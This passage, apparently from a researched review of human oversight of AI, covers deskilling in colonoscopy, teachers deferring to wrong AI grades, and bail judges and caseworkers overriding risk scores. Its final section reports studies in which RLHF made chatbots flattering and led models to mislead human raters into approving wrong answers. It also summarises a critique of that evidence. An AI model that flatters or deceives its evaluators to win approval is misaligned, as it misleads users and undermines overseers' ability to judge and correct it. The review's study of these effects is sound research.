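Doctors who work with AI may also become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

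The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors began saving the AI for people more likely to have adenomas. The effect remained after a statistical adjustment, but this could only account for differences the researchers had measured. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

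While it was switched on, AI still raised detection by about 14 points in one randomised trial and 9 in another. If those gains and the six-point loss both held, a clinic would find more adenomas overall than it did without AI once it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. The loss would matter even in a clinic that always used AI, because doctors need their own skill to find growths the AI misses.

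Deskilling could also have distorted the results of the Swedish mammography trial. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison would have made AI look more helpful than it was. There is little sign of this, since without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the screening programme had found before the trial. But the trial lasted less than two years, and Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time.

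### Why the screening trial went better

The Swedish trial and the planted-error experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the trial counted all cancers, whereas the experiments concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists' detection of those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the eye-tracking experiment. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points, which an improvement of 3.6 points on the other cancers would offset. A hospital can therefore find more cancers with AI even if its radiologists become much worse at catching the ones the AI misses.

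The way the radiologists worked probably helped too, although the trial can't show which parts of the arrangement mattered. They examined each scan before seeing the marks, and a second radiologist read the riskiest scans. Nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and experience made a large difference in Dratsch's experiment.

A mark on a scan is also quick to check, because it shows the radiologist where to look. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as working it out. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits Bainbridge's argument about checking a computer's decisions.

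Looking at the scan first is a safeguard only if radiologists read it carefully. Someone who sees a low risk score, or knows that the marks are coming, may just skim the image. Hospitals could check for this by having radiologists record a decision before the marks appear, then comparing it with their final decision, the AI's recommendation and the patient's eventual diagnosis. That would show how often the radiologist and the AI corrected each other.

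## Teachers correcting wrong AI grades, and the pooled experiments

In the experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had 1,339 Greek teachers check a wrong grade that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers treated the two sources differently, but apparently only when the grade was too strict.

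### One wrong grade with two labels

Each teacher saw one student's answer to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. A checklist marked each of the answer's five parts as right or wrong, so teachers could work out the correct grade by counting. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10. For about half of the teachers, four parts were right, so the correct grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was right, so the correct grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

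The teachers then gave their own grade. The outcome measure, the grading fairness gap, is the distance between that grade and the correct one, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points, and one who raised a harsh 5 to a 7 had a gap of 1.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Correct grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
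| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was 0.20 points, or 14%, wider for the AI. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teacher's subject, county, usual leniency and other traits, which gives a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Such adjustments usually change little in a large randomised experiment, but here the adjusted difference is about 50% larger, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

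The AI label had no significant effect when the grade was too lenient. The confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points narrower to one 0.41 points wider, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But a combined analysis found that the label had a significantly larger effect when the grade was harsh.

Every teacher reviewed a suggested grade, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. It doesn't show how well teachers would have graded without a suggestion. It also can't show how often they would replace a correct AI grade with a wrong one, because all the suggested grades were wrong.

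The label mattered less than the teachers' general failure to fully correct the grade. Even with the checklist in front of them, they closed only about half of the three-point gap when the grade was too harsh, and 36% to 40% of it when the grade was too lenient. Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes equally well under both labels, but most of the gap remained in both cases.

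Some of the remaining gap may exist because many teachers would give a weak student some credit for trying. The label still had an effect when the researchers moved the correct grade up or down by a point. Some teachers may also have been careless, because no real student's grade was at stake and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

The AI label's effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated themselves as good with technology. The label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points in each of these groups. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers, and those less confident with technology. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

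Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* takes this to show that the experts most comfortable with AI are the least likely to challenge it, but the paper itself warns that the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age, so the groups may not really differ. The result is still a reason not to assume that a school's most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

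The teachers deferred to the AI grader even though they rated it below a human colleague on ability, fairness and responsibility, and were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). An organisation therefore can't tell from a survey of reviewers' attitudes whether they will catch errors.

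Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the AI's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. They are also hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, because if teachers thought the AI less able than a colleague and deferred more to able graders, they should have deferred less to the AI. The teachers gave the ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying the decisions they had just made.

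Huang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the Danish doctors described earlier, who discounted the AI mostly when its result was reassuring. If reviewers generally accept an AI's bad news more readily than its good news, they will protect people less from wrong refusals than from wrong approvals.

### Do explanations help reviewers disagree?

Explanations might help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts. The evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs. They made some decisions without AI, some with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some with both the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons.

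With either kind of AI help, evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, GPT-4's reasons made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed its recommendations. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement and so gave evaluators less to check the reasons against, they followed its recommendations 12 points more often when its output included reasons. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

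More encouragingly, mouse tracking showed that when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, especially if it had given reasons. But people who already suspect a mistake probably click more, so this doesn't show that making evaluators read more closely would help them catch more errors.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 3,002 decisions from the same experiment. Evaluators with AI made better decisions than those without it, but explanations did not improve their decisions further, despite the extra agreement. Because each decision was pass or fail, this implies that GPT-4 was right only about half the time when an explanation changed an evaluator's mind.

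A newer version of the study is more negative. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Explanations led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The two versions differ on whether evaluators with explanations did better than those without AI, but in both, decisions made with explanations were no better than those made with a recommendation alone. Both versions measure quality by the judgement of experts, who can also be wrong about an unusual idea.

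Explanations sometimes help people accept good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

A reviewer may also read an explanation instead of checking the AI's output. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they assessed an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, reviewers looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They valued the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions as they did without them. An explanation from the system under review isn't independent information, and reading it takes time that the reviewer could spend on the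 original documents.

### What 106 experiments show on average

Experiments on people working with AI have such varied results that anyone can find one to support their opinion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in most human review.

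They measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against a person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
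| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 |

AI clearly helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. There was an average gain on creative tasks, but it is uncertain because it was not statistically significant and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

The last two rows of the table matter most for human review. In one experiment on recognising birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. Organisations often adopt an AI because it beats their staff, and in experiments where the AI was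 better than people, adding a person lowered accuracy on average.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a small experiment has often just been lucky, and the pair has to beat that lucky score. This bias can't easily explain the gain in experiments where people were stronger, since it affects those too.

The meta-analysis also measures overall performance, and most of its experiments didn't count very harmful errors separately. The AI systems tested are now old, and newer ones probably outperform people on more tasks.

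Explanations made no significant difference to how human-AI pairs performed compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. A later synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations themselves were not the main reason.

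### People overrule a confident AI and also work less

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues helps explain why a person working with a more accurate AI can do worse than the AI alone. In the first round, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and could click a link to a Google search. They learned the right answer after each one.

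The researchers had calibrated the AI's estimates, so about 80% of the statements it rated as 80% likely to be true were true, and they told participants so. Participants still overrated their own information. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements where the AI was certain than on those where it was 50% confident. This is reasonable for someone who intends to follow the AI, but many participants checked less and then overruled it anyway.

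In the fact-checking experiment, the drop in effort had only a small effect on the quality of people's information, and overconfidence caused most of the harm. Reduced effort can do more damage in other settings. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. According to Agarwal and colleagues, recruiters with a more precise AI put in nearly 40% less effort, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise one.

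### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues used the first round to work out which statements people should decide. If the AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, following the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. They estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. Their rule is to send a statement to a person only if *V*(*x*) is larger than the AI's chance of being right. The first-round results give these values for three levels of *x*.

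| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person who sees the estimate decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The best range to send to people was from 33% to 69%. The researchers predicted that this rule would get 75.1% of statements right, and it got 74.9% right in a second round with 2,000 new participants. People spent about 20 seconds per statement on average, instead of the 45 seconds needed when they decided everything, because nobody worked on the statements the AI decided.

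An organisation could use the same method without testing every arrangement. It would need calibrated estimates from the AI and a record of how often its reviewers are right at each level of the estimate, which it can collect from ordinary work if it later learns the correct answers. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This wasn't exactly true. People without the AI's estimate did 1.6 points better than the first round had predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were easy for them too.

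Some organisations already route cases in this way. MIT Solve developed a screening tool with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington that estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review", according to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*

Routing leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. When the AI's confidence is 81%, it gets about 19 of every 100 statements wrong. People would have got 21 wrong, so routing still reduces the total number of errors, but people might have caught some of the more harmful ones. If wrong refusals do more harm than wrong approvals, a benefits office should send people more of the cases the AI would refuse. It should also send them a random sample of the confident cases, because the AI's confidence estimates can become less accurate without anyone noticing.

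Routing also helps less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best rule would send people far fewer statements and be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. But their participants checked public facts, and a teacher who knows that a student has been ill might still improve on a much stronger AI.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

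Another remedy for deference is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down: making them wait for the AI's suggestion, and showing it only on request. In the experiment with 199 participants, people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions under these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

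People who commit to an answer first may also reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a first answer did not make them slower.

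Recording an answer first therefore raises both the catch rate and the false override rate. When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, doing so reduces errors only if the catch rate rises more than nine times as much as the false override rate.

Recording a first answer doesn't always make people cling to it. The Danish doctors also gave an estimate before seeing any test result, but they held on to it mainly when the new evidence came from the AI. So reviewers may need to learn from experience how reliable a particular AI is before recording their own answer first does more good than harm.

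The extra time needed to answer before seeing the AI's output depends on the task. In the fact-checking experiment, people without the AI's estimate took about 48 seconds per statement, compared with 45 for those who saw it, because both groups had to judge the statement anyway. A teacher who grades every paper before seeing the AI's grade saves no work. For a long report or a program, a reviewer would have to write a second one to record an independent answer. The reviewer could instead list beforehand what a correct version must contain, though none of these experiments tested that.

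Agarwal and colleagues did not test having people record a judgement before seeing the AI's, but they calculated that combining people's probability estimates with the AI's in the best possible way could reach 75.3%, hardly more than the 74.9% from simple routing. The people in this calculation had already seen the AI's estimate, so fully independent judgements might help somewhat more.

Routing is a less labour-intensive way to get independent judgements. When Agarwal and colleagues sent people only the statements the AI was uncertain about and hid its estimate, accuracy was 74.7%, not significantly different from the 74.9% when they showed it. An uncertain AI's estimate gives the reviewer little information, so hiding it barely affects accuracy. A school could do the same by giving teachers the papers its AI is unsure about, along with a random sample of the others, without the suggested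 grades.

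## Caseworkers and judges overriding risk scores

Many public officials have to predict events, such as whether a child will come to harm or a defendant will miss a court date, so they can't find the right answer by counting, as the Greek teachers could. Agencies often give them a risk score, which estimates the probability of the event from past records, and let them override it. The scores come from statistical models that are older and much simpler than current AI systems, but officials are free to disagree with them, just as a reviewer is free to disagree with AI output.

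### The fault in Allegheny County's scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most calls a score from 1 to 20. The tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again, and the worker sees the highest score. When any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

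The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of a family's real history, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong, though often only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, since showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical. They recalculated the scores and compared what workers did when the score they saw was right and when it was wrong. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

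| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | about 30% |

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly corrected them only in the top band.

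Even there, the correction was modest. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the wrongly labelled cases, but also 34% of all labelled cases. Most of the labels they rejected were therefore correct, unless at least 40% of all the labels were wrong. Rejecting a correct label isn't always a mistake, though, because the score covers only part of what matters. The county may have investigated the family recently, or the call may not describe anything that amounts to neglect.

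The workers had plenty of information besides the score. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which still showed the family's true history. Unlike later recruits, they had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had displayed the data behind each score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. An AI system that summarises a family's file would carry the same risk.

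The study compares workers' decisions with the corrected score, not with what happened to the children. Someone who sees the same records the tool uses will tend to agree with the corrected score even if it predicts harm badly. The recalculation could also reflect later changes to a case, such as a new suspect, although De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The investigations offer some support for the workers' judgement. In the band from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

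### Outcomes that nobody sees

An investigation can show whether a worker was right to order it, but nobody learns what one would have found in a family the worker screened out. Similarly, a bail judge's mistake is obvious when a defendant released against a recommendation disappears, but nobody can learn whether a defendant jailed against a recommendation would have come to court. Court records therefore aren't enough to calculate a judge's false override rate.

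Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The researchers call either outcome misconduct. An algorithm scores each risk from 1 to 6 and recommends detention when the arrest score is 6. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

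Guessing the missing outcomes can't settle how judges compare with the algorithm, because the share of judges who did worse is anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the jailed defendants would have behaved well.

The researchers relied instead on the court's near-random assignment of cases. Judges working at similar times get similar groups of defendants, so outcomes among the people lenient judges release help estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of their defendants, and the misconduct rates among those released are 12%, 13% and 13.5%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the whole group, including the people who were jailed.

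Angelova and colleagues repeated this at a range of score cutoffs, each time for the defendants who scored below the cutoff. This gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing those defendants and no others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff that released the same share of defendants, because a strict judge could otherwise look skilful just by releasing fewer people.

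The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The result does not depend heavily on how far the lines extend. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate is less certain, and the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if all defendants had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the rate among those they jailed would have been only about 9%. Within the margin of error, that rate could be as high as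 about 20%, so the jailed defendants may have been somewhat riskier, but the judges were not good at telling the two groups apart.

### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are about six people, and the estimates are too noisy to identify them reliably. To compare judges, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as high-skill if the evidence left more than a 10% chance that he or she beat the algorithm. Even with this generous test, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' was 3.5 points above it.

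High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these were weak indicators of risk. They were more willing to release people despite an official's note of aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a case in which a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage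 points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rates barely changed.

High-skill judges may have done better partly because of the release conditions they set, and not only because they predicted better. They were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, some high-skill judges succeeded by changing defendants' behavior rather than by choosing better whom to release. That would still be useful, but a reviewer who can only approve or reject a recommendation can't do it.

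### People who know only what the score knows

Judges see some things the algorithm doesn't, but the people Green and Chen tested in *Disparate Interactions* (2019) had almost no such advantage. Green and Chen asked 554 online participants to estimate the risk that real defendants would miss court or face a new arrest. Each defendant's profile contained the five facts the risk model used, plus race and gender. Each estimate earned 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise.

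| Who predicts | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who see the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants did better when they saw the risk score, but they would have done better still by copying it. Only 24% of those who saw the score outperformed it across the 25 defendants they assessed, and more confident participants did slightly worse. The participants were lay people, so the results are weaker evidence about judges than the bail study is.

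Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. People did best when they made a prediction, saw the score and then revised their prediction. In the bail task, this closed 60% of the performance gap between unaided people and the score, compared with 46% when people saw the score from the start. For loans, the figures were 82% and 68%. Explaining the score made no significant difference.

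Telling people the outcome after each case made their predictions worse, although similar feedback seemed to help the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment. After seeing whether the first defendant had offended, many participants began predicting risks near 0% or 100%. A program either has a bug or it doesn't, but a 30% risk estimate isn't necessarily wrong if the defendant offends. People who review forecasts need to see results for many similar cases together.

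Green and Chen also found that participants generally didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. Doing so would have been hard, because participants saw little beyond the facts the model used and had almost no way of knowing which defendants would act contrary to its prediction.

### A trial that followed every child

Hospital records largely solve the problem of missing outcomes in child welfare, because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county from 2020 to 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 that summarised the family's history but excluded the new allegation.

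Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. A broader index of harm also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Investigation rates hardly varied with the score, so the teams were not just following it and seem to have chosen better on other grounds. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available and 6% when it was not.

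The teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in their notes more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that having a summary of the family's past let workers focus more on the current allegation. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

The trial shows that the score helped the workers. It provides weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group where the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score would have done better than the algorithm alone, but that estimate depends on modelling.

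### Do overrides widen or narrow racial gaps?

In Allegheny County, child welfare workers' overrides of a risk-scoring tool appear to have narrowed racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every case the tool rated high-risk.

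| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the tool-only rule would have meant investigating more children of both races, which could exaggerate the gap. But investigating only the cases with the mandatory label would have covered far fewer children and still produced a gap of 11.7 points (32.5% against 20.8%). The workers therefore seem to have held the gap down, although mostly by keeping it near its level before the tool was introduced.

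A smaller gap doesn't show that workers chose the right families. In their original analysis, the researchers found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues now think the data aren't enough to determine which is more accurate, partly because an investigation can itself lead to the outcome the tool predicts.

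Overrides have widened racial gaps elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more. In the first experiment by Green and Chen, participants raised the risk above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this difference seems to have come from participants adding risk for previous arrests, which the score already included and which were more common among the Black defendants. Having people predict before they saw the score greatly reduced the racial differences in how they used it.

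Decisions can be both fair and accurate. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, about a third of bail judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants of equal risk, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to have these smaller gaps. In Colorado, teams that could see the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up less than 4% of the sample.

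### Why the same power had different results

Allegheny's workers and the bail judges could both override an algorithm, but the two studies tested different skills. The workers had to notice that a score was based on incomplete data, while the judges had to predict better than an algorithm that was working properly. The judges might have noticed a blank criminal record just as easily, and the workers might have done badly compared with a sound score. Some of the difference in results therefore comes from what each study measured.

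Whether reviewers can catch an error also depends on its kind. A worker can spot missing data when a low score contradicts a full file, but an ordinary forecast that turns out wrong may give no sign beforehand. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, and most of them misweighted the extra details in the report. The Colorado teams discussed each family together and knew that the score ignored the new allegation, so they knew what they could add. Telling reviewers which information a system leaves out may help them more than explaining what it uses.

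Officials also override recommendations for reasons unrelated to what they know. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice may expect more of the blame if the release goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct changed little, so public scrutiny affected how often judges overrode the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions.

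Agencies can sometimes learn whose overrides to trust. In the main bail study, judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second half. Judges who performed one point worse than the algorithm in the early cases performed, on average, about 0.7 points worse than it in the later ones. A court that assigns cases at random could use its own records to decide how much discretion to allow, but it would need many cases per judge and would have to measure the judges again if it adopted a new algorithm.

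## People judging the work of models more capable than they are

People's ratings of a chatbot's answers change the chatbot, because developers use them to train it, whereas a bail judge who overrides a risk score leaves the score unchanged. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of the chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters approve an error because they can't see it, training may make that error more common.

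### Random mistakes and mistakes that training rewards

Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the wrong ones look like. Training still favours right answers, because raters approve them three times as often. But if one kind of wrong answer is so convincing that raters approve it 95% of the time, training favours it over right answers.

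Training a model can reduce the share of its errors that raters catch. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and raters recognise half of those errors. If training removes every error they recognise, the model is wrong only 10% of the time, but raters catch none of the remaining errors. A catch rate measured before training, or on errors planted at random, is therefore weak evidence of how many of the remaining errors raters will catch.

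Raters have consistent preferences that training can pick up. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in one test.

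### Raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people get worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models were small and are now old. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and they could see the model's answer and argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

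Wen and colleagues trained each reading model with one of two reward models. One was built from people's ratings of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated their reviewers, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
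|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Reading reviewers used their full three minutes both times, and programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so complacency doesn't explain this. The middle column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't just because training removed the obvious errors.

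However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models were never given the passages. Training therefore rewarded convincing arguments, since it could hardly reward right answers. When they fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely exceeded guessing but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems fragile.

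Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and people in the original experiment did approve more wrong answers. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that training can have this effect when whoever supplies the reward lacks the information to judge, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

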